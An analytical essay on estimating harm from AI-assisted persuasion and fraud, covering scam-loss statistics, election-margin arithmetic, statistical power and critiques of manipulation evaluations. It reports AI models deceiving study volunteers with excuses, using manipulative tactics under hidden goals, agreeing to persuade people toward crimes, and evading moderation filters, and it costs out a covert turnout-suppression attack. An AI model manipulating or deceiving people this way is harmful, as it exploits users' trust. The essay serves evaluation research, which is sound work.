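The study does show that an AI from early 2025 could keep up a friendship for a week without most people realizing it was an AI. A few volunteers had doubts but accepted the AI's excuses, and when the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which. But volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so the study couldn't measure how many strangers would have replied, and someone willing to install a free app might still refuse to transfer a pension.

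Automatic filters offered little protection at this stage. Gressel and colleagues ran three moderation tools on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations, and none of the tools correctly identified any of them. One of these tools flagged 97.6% of synthetic tax scams, which contain threats and demands, whereas the early part of a romance scam consists mostly of kind messages. If a human specialist then takes over to ask for the money, the AI company may never see the obviously criminal part.

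### How much of the rise in losses is due to AI

Reported fraud is growing quickly. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. The FBI received just over a million complaints of internet crime, with losses of $20.9 billion, and fraud accounted for 85% of those losses. The same victim can report to both agencies, so adding the totals could count some losses twice.

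Both totals are too low. Lois Greisman of the FTC said that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The size of that fraction is uncertain. The Consumer Federation of America estimates the true cost at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure, as reported in beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

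In 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of this, and romance and confidence fraud for only $19 million. The Consumer Federation's figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud adds no new evidence about AI, because it is almost exactly the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the same factor of seven.

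The true figure could be much higher or lower than $893 million. The FBI thinks many victims of investment scams don't realise that AI was involved, and a victim would usually have no way of knowing that a scammer wrote messages with ChatGPT's help. But the label covers any complaint that refers to AI, which could include people who bought shares in a fake AI company from a scammer who didn't use AI. Even if AI was involved, the victim might have lost the money without it, and the FBI doesn't try to measure the marginal effect.

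The history of the losses doesn't point clearly to AI either:

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the two years of fastest growth came before fraudsters could have used it much. In dollars, the largest increases were in 2024 and 2025, so AI could have contributed to them. But losses were already rising steeply, and nobody knows how much they would have risen without AI.

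Several other things changed over the same years. Scammers have come to favour social media for reaching people, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher than in 2020* (2026). More than half of the FBI's total for 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia built an industry on forced labour. The FBI says such groups largely run cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Greisman also attributed the latest jump partly to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. AI may have helped with some of this, for example by keeping more victims in conversation for longer, but none of it requires AI.

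Losses reported to the FBI rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025, and the published figures are compatible with AI having caused almost none of that rise, about a fifth of it, or all of it. AI would explain about a fifth if it caused all of the labelled $893 million and AI-assisted fraud caused no losses in 2024. It would explain the whole rise if it caused almost five times the labelled amount. It would explain almost none if human operators would have defrauded most of the victims who lost the $893 million anyway.

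AI has probably added something, because every recent insider in the interviews used it and people seldom keep using a tool that doesn't help. The FBI's count doesn't measure how much AI has added, and since 2025 is the first year with a count, there is no trend to examine yet. Records seized from scam companies might be more useful if they showed how many victims each worker brought in before and after the company started using AI. Researchers would still have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed in the meantime.

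## When small effects add up to large harm

Fraud losses are additive, so the total is the average loss multiplied by the number of people. A changed election result is a threshold harm, because it occurs only if the attacker's total effect exceeds the margin of victory. Other harms require influencing only a few people. A recruiter for a violent group may succeed with one or two, even if millions ignore or despise the message. The average reaction is almost useless for judging that danger, because nearly all the danger comes from a tiny minority who hardly affect the average.

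### Many people at small risk

In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few at high risk. Treating only the patients at highest risk may therefore prevent fewer cases than lowering everyone's risk slightly.

Additive harm from AI misuse can come mostly from people who each face little risk. Suppose a scam reaches 1,000 vulnerable people, who each have a one-in-20 chance of paying, and ten million others, who each have a one-in-100,000 chance. On average, 50 of the vulnerable people and 100 of the others would pay. A bank that protected the vulnerable group perfectly would prevent a third of the cases, while a filter that stopped half of all the messages would prevent half.

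Rose's argument depends on the numbers. If each of the ten million had only a one-in-a-million chance of paying, ten would become victims, and the bank would do better to concentrate on the vulnerable. A threat model therefore needs both the size and the risk of each group.

### The votes needed to change a result

Take an election with 5 million votes and a margin of 25,000. A switched vote changes the margin by two and an abstention by one:

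**change in margin = 2 × votes switched + opposing voters kept at home**

The attacker therefore needs 12,501 switches or 25,001 abstentions. If the attacker can reach one million of the leading candidate's supporters, the requirements are:

| Margin | Switches needed | Abstentions needed | Turnout effect needed on one million supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 12,501 | 25,001 | 2.5 points |
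| 5,000 | 2,501 | 5,001 | 0.5 points |

Field estimates of the effect differ widely. The Acronym experiment estimated that turnout fell by 0.3 points among people who leaned towards the candidate under attack, which would remove 3,000 votes. The observational study of voter-suppression adverts in 2016 estimated a fall of 1.9 points, which would remove 19,000. Neither would overturn a margin of 25,000 votes, and only the higher estimate would overturn a margin of 5,000.

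The lower figure is more credible because it comes from a randomised experiment. An attacker who achieved it would have to reach about 1.7 million of the leader's supporters to overturn the 5,000-vote margin. This would cost about $7.5 million, at the experiment's rate of roughly $1,500 per abstention.

Elections this close are a small share of the total, but there are many elections. *Why Voter Mobilization Matters* (Green and Gerber, 2019) reports that nine races for the US House of Representatives in 2018 had a margin under 1%, and ten more had a margin under 2%. It also reports that 89% of Americans live somewhere with at least one close election for federal or state office within six years. In primaries and municipal elections, the margin is often below 500 votes.

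If an attacker had kept 0.3% of one candidate's voters at home in an evenly divided district, the margin would have moved by about 0.15% of the vote. That might have changed one of the nine closest House races. An effect of 1.9% would have moved the margin by nearly 1%, enough to change most of them. But control of the House also depends on a threshold, and Democrats won 235 of the 435 seats that year, so they would have kept their majority even if they had lost nine more.

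Far fewer votes can decide a smaller contest. In 1998 a well-organised campaign mobilised hundreds of churchgoers in low-turnout Republican primaries for the Kansas State Board of Education, and conservatives gained a six-to-four majority. The next year the board voted by the same margin to drop evolution from the state's science standards. Control changed hands several times after that. Green and Gerber suspect that very few Kansans changed their minds about evolution, and that control shifted because different people turned up to vote. The 1998 campaign was ordinary politics, but a covert operation could also swing a small contest by changing who votes.

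### The chance of winning before anyone votes

Attackers have to act before they know the margin. What they can change is the probability of winning, which depends on the expected margin and on how far forecasts tend to miss:

**chance of winning = Φ(expected margin ÷ forecast error)**

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, and the forecast error is the standard deviation of the difference between the forecast margin and the real one. In an even race, the expected margin is zero and the chance of winning is 50%. Suppose the forecast error is four points and the attacker moves the margin by half a point. The chance of winning is then Φ(0.5/4) = Φ(0.125), or about 55%, so the attack raises it by about five percentage points.

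In an election with 5 million votes, half a percentage point is 25,000 votes. If the race is even, each extra 5,000 votes adds about one percentage point to the chance of winning. The 3,000 abstentions from the lower estimate would therefore add about 0.6 points, and the 19,000 from the higher one about 3.8. This means that, before the election, threshold harm behaves almost like additive harm. An attack too small to overturn a typical margin still has some chance of deciding the result.

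The race has to be close for this to work. If the attacker's candidate trails by eight points, the same half-point shift raises the chance of winning only from 2.3% to 3.0%. Better forecasts make a close race a more attractive target. With a forecast error of two points, moving an even race by half a point adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning instead of five.

An attacker who moved the margin by half a point in each of 20 evenly matched races could expect to change one result. The other 19 attacks would leave the winner unchanged, so someone who looked only at who won would usually conclude that the attacks had failed.

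### Harm that needs only a few people

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that promotes political violence. One in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people, already sympathises with violence, and the chatbot raises each sympathiser's chance of attempting an attack by one percentage point. It has no effect on anyone else. We would expect ten additional attempted attacks, although the average increase across all users is only one in a million.

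The harm equation still gives the right answer if someone enters the one-in-a-million figure, but nobody could estimate that figure from an ordinary sample. The largest chatbot persuasion study had about 77,000 participants. A random sample of that size would include about eight sympathisers, and the expected number of additional attacks would be 0.08. Measuring average opinion would not help either. If all 1,000 sympathisers moved from one end of a 100-point scale to the other, the average for ten million people would change by 0.01 points.

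A recruitment video could even lower average support for a group while gaining it recruits. If the video disgusted 99 viewers in 100 and attracted the other one, a survey would show that average support had fallen.

Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, repeat a comparison with bulletproof vests. A vest has a large effect on survival among people who get shot. The effect is tiny when averaged over everyone, including the millions who never get shot, but police officers still have good reason to wear one. Similarly, to estimate the danger from recruitment, researchers would have to study people who are already close to violence.

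### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about whether small effects matter, and part of the small-effects model depends on the answer. They often measure effects with the correlation *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one perfectly predicts the other.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, defend small effects with an example from the psychologist Robert Abelson (1985). Abelson found that a baseball player's skill correlates only about .056 with whether he gets a hit in a single attempt. But a typical player bats about 550 times in a season, and over that many attempts skill separates winning teams from losing ones. Funder and Ozer conclude that a correlation of .05 is very small for a single event but may have important consequences before long. They also imagine a consultant choosing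 between two television adverts for an audience of 30 million, where a difference of .05 in effectiveness would obviously matter.

A correlation of .05, which psychologists call "very small", would matter a great deal in a large audience. By a conversion that Funder and Ozer describe, it is like a success rate of 52.5% in one group and 47.5% in another of the same size. Among 30 million viewers, a difference of five percentage points is 1.5 million people. The effects in the election example are far smaller, since a turnout effect of 0.3 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of roughly .003.

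Drawing on genetics, Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow (2022) argue in *Small Effects* that complex behaviour probably has many causes, so any one cause is likely to have only a small effect. They add that journals which demand large effects encourage researchers to exaggerate.

Critics replied that this could excuse almost any result. Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, looked at 48 works that cited Götz and his co-authors. Of these, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered an argument against its importance. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims an effect is important to name the processes that would enlarge or shrink it outside the study, so that others can check. For example, an effect might grow if it repeats or spreads from person to person, and shrink if people get used to the message or push back against it. Primbs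 and colleagues likewise say that researchers must show, not just assert, that effects accumulate.

The newest reply is mathematical. Berggren and Flake (2026), in *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term*, point out that Abelson measured "skill" by a player's long-run batting average. He was therefore using the long-run result to predict itself, and over enough attempts it had to explain everything. For a cause that does not vary over time, the general rule is:

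**share of long-run variation explained = stable variation due to this cause ÷ all stable variation**

With Abelson's figures, skill explains about 0.3% of the variation in single attempts and about 75% after 1,000 attempts. If just 5% of the remaining variation came from other lasting influences, skill would explain about 6% after 1,000 attempts instead of 75%. Berggren and Flake also show that a cause whose influence fluctuates from day to day can explain less of the variation in the long run than it did at first.

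This is a serious objection to the claim that a weak influence will eventually dominate someone's behaviour. It is a much less serious objection to the claim that a weak influence on millions of people causes many harmful acts, because the harm equation counts acts, regardless of what share of the variation the attacker explains. Berggren and Flake accept this in the case of aspirin, which has a correlation of only .034 with avoiding a heart attack. In the trial they discuss, aspirin cut the risk by almost half, from 1.71% to 0.93%. They say the low correlation matters little there because doctors can reliably give people aspirin and get the effect.

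Adding up an effect across people is therefore better justified than adding it up over time within one person. But Anvari and colleagues' demand still applies to the attacker's case, since the effect on the ten-millionth person may be smaller than the effect on each of the first thousand.

### Whether effects shrink at scale

Governments have tried something similar with nudges, light interventions such as reminders or simpler letters that try to change behaviour without bans or large changes to financial incentives. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with 126 trials run by two American government teams, covering 23 million people. Nudges raised the share of people who did what was intended by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 in the government trials.

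DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the journal and government results to selective publication, so the gap doesn't show that nudges lose five-sixths of their effect when governments use them widely. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) cites the comparison as evidence of "smaller-than-anticipated impacts at scale". DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to reach a journal. The typical group that received a nudge in the journal trials had only 484 people, so a modest effect usually reached significance only when chance exaggerated it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that the journal average would have been 3.9 points without this selection.

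Most of the remaining drop, from 3.9 points to 1.4, comes from differences between the nudges, such as the academic trials' greater use of in-person contact. The comparison is therefore a good reason to distrust impressive results from small published studies, but much weaker evidence that the same message becomes less effective when more people receive it. The biggest chatbot experiments had thousands or tens of thousands of participants, so their results need less discounting for luck, but they still need some discounting because participants were paid for their attention.

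An attacker may also do better than the government average of 1.4 points. That figure covers every nudge the government teams tried, while an attacker can test several messages and send only the best. The teams also work under institutional constraints that an attacker can ignore.

DellaVigna and Linos did not study the problems that appear only when a programme is big enough to change its surroundings. One fraudster sending fake delivery texts will fool some people, but if a thousand fraudsters do it every week, people will learn to delete delivery texts, phone companies will block more of them, and the fraudsters will compete for the same few victims. Total losses could still rise, but more slowly than the number of messages.

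### Repeated contact with the same people

Doubling the number of contacts by reaching new people is different from contacting the same people twice. The 2025 study of 707 political issues found that around 40% of a chatbot's effect on opinion remained after a month. If each monthly conversation had the same effect and each effect kept fading at that rate, the total would approach a ceiling:

**highest total effect = effect of one contact ÷ (1 − share remaining at the next contact)**

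One divided by 0.6 is about 1.7, so even years of monthly conversations would have less than twice the effect of a single conversation. Weekly contact would raise the limit to about five times that effect, and daily contact to about 33 times. The limit would also be higher if part of the effect never faded, which the longer follow-ups suggest is possible.

The calculation assumes that people respond to the thirtieth message as strongly as to the first, which is doubtful. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a second dose of partisan news added less than the first, or nothing. Hearing the other side's arguments can also undo the effect.

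Baum and colleagues tried to measure whether the effects of partisan news accumulate. In a survey that began with 7,393 Americans, they showed people articles for or against legalising marijuana in one or both of two waves, a week apart. Across this and two further experiments, they found that a short article or video clip could influence opinion for up to a week. But they concluded that properly testing whether two exposures have more effect than one would require an unrealistic number of participants. Accumulation therefore remains possible but unproven.

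The longest campaigns so far, the covert chatbot experiment and Acronym's eight months of advertising, gave little sign of it.

Adding more apparent speakers may face a similar limit. Anvari and colleagues cite a 1969 street experiment in which a group of people stood looking up at an empty sky while researchers counted how many passers-by looked up too. Making the group larger than five made little difference. If online opinion works the same way, a thousand fake accounts in one discussion might be hardly more convincing than a handful, and their operator would gain more by spreading them over many discussions.

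### Rivals and whole campaigns

In elections, opposing campaigns can also cancel out each other's effect on the margin. If both parties send AI messages that are equally effective at keeping opponents at home, the margin stays the same, but thousands of people on each side are still harmed because they have lost their say. In fraud, no opposing campaign returns the victims' money, and a second fraudster adds more victims.

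The evidence on whole campaigns comes from Enos and Fowler's *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, which compares people who lived in the same television market but on opposite sides of a state border during the 2012 US presidential race. People around Denver, for instance, saw the same adverts and news whether they lived in Colorado, which both campaigns fought hard for, or in Wyoming, which neither did. A difference in turnout between them should therefore reflect door-knocking, calls and mail.

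They found that campaigning raised turnout by about four percentage points in battleground states and by seven to eight points in the most heavily targeted ones. They estimate that 2.6 million people in total voted because of the campaigns. Turnout rose roughly in proportion to the campaigns' effort, with no sign that later contacts had less effect.

Romney's internal records let us check whether small effects add up to this. In Nevada, the state it targeted most intensely, his campaign attempted about five phone calls per eligible voter, plus some mail and door-knocking. The table multiplies those attempts by two sets of estimates from turnout experiments: the averages that Enos and Fowler cite, and Mann and Haenschen's later figures for high-salience elections.

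| Type of contact | Attempts per eligible voter | Effect per attempt, cited by Enos and Fowler | Effect per attempt, Mann and Haenschen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.04 to 0.27 points |
| Mail | 0.7 | 0.7 points | 0.28 points |
| Door knocks | 0.5 | 1.0 point | 0.76 to 0.92 points |
| **Predicted rise in turnout** | | **3.0 points** | **0.8 to 2.0 points** |

If Obama's campaign made as many attempts, adding up the individual effects gives a rise of about six points with the older estimates, close to the seven or eight that Enos and Fowler found. With the later estimates, it gives only 1.6 to 4 points. If the later estimates are right, either the contacts reinforced one another, or the campaigns chose their targets better than the experimenters did, or the comparison across borders measured the effect of something besides campaigning.

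The last possibility is hard to rule out because battleground status isn't assigned at random. People in a battleground state may talk about the election more or feel that their vote counts for more. Enos and Fowler checked for this and found that people on the two sides of the border had similar turnout in 2010 and similar interest in politics in early 2012. They also found that battleground status made no clear difference to turnout between 1980 and 2000, before campaigns expanded their direct contact with voters. These checks make a large effect plausible, but the estimate of seven or eight points is less certain than one from a randomised experiment.

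The same study also best illustrates how the effects of opposing campaigns can cancel out. Campaigning raised turnout by 11.3 percentage points in the most Republican group and 10.8 points in the most Democratic one. *The surprising parity of the 2012 ground game* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) notes that Republicans were reportedly trying to catch up with Obama's methods, yet Obama's campaign had no clear advantage in getting supporters to vote. With a million such supporters on each side, the campaigns would have brought out 113,000 extra Republican voters and 108,000 extra Democratic voters, changing the margin by only 5,000 votes.

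Each campaign still had an effect. If one side had stopped, it would have lost more than 100,000 votes relative to the other. An attacker who joins such a contest adds to one side's effort, and rivals cancel out the attack only if they do more because of it. They can't respond directly to a covert operation they haven't noticed.

The 2012 campaigns attempted hundreds of millions of contacts and spent more than a billion dollars to achieve their effect. Television and internet advertising contributed little to it. Green and Gerber find that more personal contact raises turnout more but is harder to repeat on a large scale. AI conversations can be both personal and numerous, so they could weaken this trade-off if voters respond to them more as they do to a canvasser's visit than to a prerecorded call.

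## What size of effect an evaluation can detect

A turnout effect of half a percentage point can overturn a 5,000-vote margin, and some frauds are profitable with one victim per 100,000 messages. A company that tests a new model on a few thousand volunteers may have no chance of detecting effects that small. Before recruiting anyone, evaluators can calculate what size of effect their test could detect.

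### How many people a test needs

Suppose an evaluator has a random half of the participants talk with a persuasive chatbot, then counts how many people in each half sign a petition. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the two counts would differ a little because the halves contain different people. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true effect.

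A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass that test only half the time, since luck is as likely to shrink it as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of passing, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the study's minimum detectable effect. Larger groups have smaller standard errors, and solving for the group size gives a common rule of thumb:

**people per group = 16 × variance ÷ effect²**

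The variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the share of people who do the thing multiplied by the share who don't, so an even split has a variance of 0.25. One percentage point counts as 0.01.

| Outcome without the AI | Effect to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 points | 1,600 |
| Even split | 1 point | 40,000 |
| Even split | 0.3 points | 444,000 |
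| 0.1% pay a fraudster | Rises to 0.2% | 24,000 |
| 0.001% pay a fraudster | Rises to 0.002% | 2.4 million |

Detecting an effect a tenth of the size takes 100 times as many people, because the rule divides by the square of the effect. The 0.3 points in the third row is the estimated drop in turnout among Trump leaners in the Acronym experiment. The last row is the delivery-fee scam described at the start, in which AI doubled the conversion rate from one in 100,000 to one in 50,000.

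A fraud test with 1,000 participants would probably record no victims at all. That sounds reassuring, but a version of the same arithmetic, known as the rule of three, shows how little it rules out:

**highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ number of people tested**

If an evaluation of 1,000 people finds no victims, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 victims per million people. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no victims among 1,000 people would be less than 5%. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same threshold, the evaluator would need 300,000 participants and no victims.

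Advertisers have the same difficulty, even though they can experiment on millions of customers. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on adverts. In the median experiment, the confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. An estimated return of 20% could therefore mean anything from a 30% loss to a 70% gain.

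Small effects on sales are hard to detect because people's spending varies so much. Lewis and Rao found that its standard deviation was commonly ten times the average. In an invented example, a shop's customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit. An advert that costs ten cents per person breaks even if it adds 20 cents to average sales. Detecting those 20 cents would take 4 million customers per group. Telling an advert that breaks even from one that returns 50% would take 16 million per group.

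An effect can therefore be worth paying for and still be too small to measure. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, makes the same point. The same may be true of political influence. A campaign could gain votes from AI messages without being able to prove it, and an outside evaluator with a smaller sample would be even less likely to succeed. A fraudster can measure his results more easily because he can count the payments.

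### Why "no significant effect" doesn't mean safe

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* estimates that a chatbot covertly arguing about basic income for eight weeks moved people's answers to a yes-or-no question by one percentage point towards whichever side it argued. The standard error was 1.36 points, so the minimum detectable effect was about 3.8 points. The researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction and lowers this minimum to about 3.4 points. If the true effect were one point, a standard two-sided test on an experiment of this size would miss it almost nine times in ten.

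Whether a result is "not significant" thus depends on the study as much as on the chatbot. In a test on 50 people, nearly every chatbot would be rated "not significantly persuasive". A company could therefore get this result on purpose by recruiting fewer participants.

The upper confidence bound, the largest effect that fits the data reasonably well, is more informative. In the covert experiment it was 3.7 points. In the earlier example of 500,000 chatbot users who preferred the other candidate, a one-point shift won over 5,000 of them. A 3.7-point shift would win over 18,500, and the experiment's data are compatible with a shift that large or with no shift at all.

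An equivalence test uses this bound to decide whether a model passes. Before the study, the evaluator sets the largest acceptable effect, and the model passes only if the data rule out anything larger. A full equivalence test also checks for large effects in the opposite direction, but only the upper side matters for harm. The usual bound for such a one-sided test is 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, or 3.2 points in the covert experiment. The chatbot would therefore pass with a limit of five points but fail with a limit of one.

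Equivalence tests also need large samples to study small effects. If a chatbot had no effect on an evenly split outcome, an evaluator would need about 31,000 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect was below one percentage point. A company that recruits too few people tends to get the result it wants from an ordinary test, but tends to fail an equivalence test.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk. Google found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier ones, but "did not see evidence" that it was better at it. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out that on one measure, the odds of people reversing their position had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars covered almost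 the whole chart, so even this increase was not statistically significant.

In an analysis published with the research organisation FAR.AI, Kowal and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the new model was more effective. They may be right, but with error bars that wide, the result is only weak evidence of an increase. The safest reading is that the test was too imprecise to show whether effectiveness increased, and reporting an upper bound would have made this clear.

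### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind later published the method behind those tests, with much more data. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. A third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model, which had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive and was not instructed to use manipulative tactics. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

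Afterwards, participants could act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3. The investors could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. The supplement group could ask for health advice and give up some of their bonus for a trial pack. The funds, supplements and charities were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

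The table compares the group whose AI had instructions to manipulate with the group that saw cards. The differences and ranges are calculated from the study's counts, with no correction for multiple comparisons.

| Action | Cards | AI | Difference in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 33.6% | 40.3% | 6.7 | 2.9 to 10.6 |
| Donate to a campaign | 12.1% | 14.7% | 2.6 | −0.1 to 5.3 |
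| Ask for a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.7% | 2.7 | −0.6 to 6.0 |
| Stake money on the strategy | 52.1% | 62.3% | 10.3 | 6.1 to 14.4 |
| Ask for health advice | 20.4% | 21.4% | 1.1 | −2.4 to 4.5 |
| Pay for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 11.0% | 1.3 | −1.3 to 3.9 |

Four of the six effects are not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with each of them being about four points or more. An extra 5.3 donors per 100 conversations would be 53,000 extra donors per million conversations.

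The donation result also shows how much statistical significance depends on sample size. The two AI groups had almost the same donation rate, and neither differed significantly from the card group. When they are combined, their rate is 2.6 points higher than the card group's, with a margin of error of 2.3, which is significant. This comparison was unplanned and is one of many possible ones, so it is weak evidence that the AI raised donations. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the original result as evidence that the AI failed to raise them.

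Splitting a sample of 10,101 across three topics, three countries and three groups leaves about 370 people in each combination, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points in an evenly split outcome. Combining the countries lowers the smallest detectable difference to about six points, but 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and a Western country showed a significant difference. Results on one topic didn't predict results on another either, since the AI did best on investments and worst on health.

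The study measures the change in probability in the harm equation, for actions as well as opinions. Because the comparison group also saw slanted arguments, it comes close to measuring a marginal effect, the advantage of a manipulative chatbot over a manipulative leaflet. It does not measure exposure, because everyone had to exchange at least five messages with the AI. It also does not measure how many people an attacker could target, and it deliberately keeps the harm per act tiny.

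Akbulut and colleagues say they chose low-stakes outcomes partly because slight harm to individuals could add up to large harm to a society. Their experiments are too small to test this small-effects model. They can detect effects of several points but not the tenths of a point that could matter in a close election.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes the method as a validated toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world", but the post also says, more accurately, that behaviour in the lab does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors".

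### Counting manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model used any of eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Evaluators could count tactics instead of running expensive human trials if more manipulation meant more harm.

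Although their counts differed, the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any of the six actions. Beliefs changed less after conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more after those in which it disparaged a group of people or cast doubt on sources such as the news. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. The belief findings are correlations, so a model may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

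Here, as elsewhere, "no significant difference" does not rule out a real one. On petitions, the group whose AI was instructed to manipulate was ahead by 1.6 points, and the data are consistent with a lead of up to 5.5. Manipulative tactics could therefore increase the AI's influence, though the number of tactics is clearly a poor guide to how much.

The counts are also unreliable. Another language model did the counting, and it was right 95% of the time on a set of clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include hard cases. On a small sample from the second set, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would produce, and with ordinary people even less.

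### Willingness to persuade

Kowal and colleagues test an earlier step, whether a model will try to persuade at all. Their Attempt-to-Persuade Eval asks models to argue for positions ranging from cake being better than pie to joining a terrorist group. Leading models almost always refuse a direct request for help with a crime, but in August 2025 many of them agreed to persuade someone else to commit one.

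By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on how much reasoning it did before answering, a setting with no obvious connection to safety. The rate was about 90% with little reasoning and about 25% with a lot. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are most useful as evidence that the rate can jump between versions.

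Willingness determines whether an attacker can run the campaign with that model, but it is not one of the four factors in the harm equation. The test does not measure how many people the campaign would reach, how many of them the argument would persuade, or what they would then do, so a model could agree to every request and still persuade nobody.

A refusal rate can still be valuable because it is easy to measure precisely. An evaluator can send a model 100,000 requests without endangering anyone. But small samples are as misleading here as in human trials. If a model refused all 100 requests in a test, then by the rule of three it might still agree to as many as 3% of such requests. An attacker who tried 100 times at that rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

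Refusals offer much less protection against the small-effects threats in elections and fraud. In the August 2025 tests, several leading models argued for controversial political positions nearly every time, which is unsurprising because writing persuasive text for a cause is ordinary work. In fraud, a request for a friendly reminder about a delivery fee doesn't look like a request to recruit terrorists, and a model that refused it would be useless to real delivery companies.

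### Simulated voters

If human participants are too few or too expensive, evaluators can have one language model try to persuade a second model playing a voter. The first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) reports both kinds of test. In the first, 8,913 people rated their agreement with statements such as "disposable plastics should be banned" from 1 to 10, talked to a model that argued the other way, and rated it again. The second repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o4-mini as the voter.

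On average, 51% of the human ratings moved in the intended direction, compared with 76% of the simulated ones. The average shift was 2.05 points for people and 2.78 for the simulated voter. The report concluded that language models "cannot serve as direct simulators" of how easily humans are persuaded.

Even the human figures are hard to interpret, because the report describes no control group. Some people give a different answer the second time without any persuasion. The models always argued against the participant's first answer, so anyone who carelessly chose an extreme number at first and a more moderate one later would have counted as a success.

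The report suggests that simulated voters might still be useful for comparing models because the two sets of results followed similar trends, but the trends matched only partly. Claude Sonnet 4 came first of nine models with both audiences, and a Qwen model came last. But GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter and second to last with people.

The February 2026 edition, also called *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested ten newer models only on simulated voters. The models moved the voter's opinion in the intended direction in 82% to 99% of conversations and won its vote in 65% to 94%. The report cites these results as evidence that newer models are significantly more persuasive. But the two measures rank the models differently. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 had the lowest success rate on opinions and the highest on votes. Success rates near 99% also leave little room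 for a better model to score higher.

Other research suggests why simulated audiences are too easy to persuade. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real customers in 2,790 sales conversations with known outcomes. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept considering the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. Almost everyone targeted by a fraud decides not to buy, so a simulated conversion rate would be least reliable for fraud, where the harm equation depends on it most.

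*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that none of the models it tested could reproduce people's starting opinions. When the researchers supplied the real opinions, some models' changes of opinion no longer differed significantly from those of humans. This is another finding of "no significant difference", and other results in the study suggest that the match was imperfect. The models' simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but in smaller steps, and the models could not predict which comments people would find most convincing.

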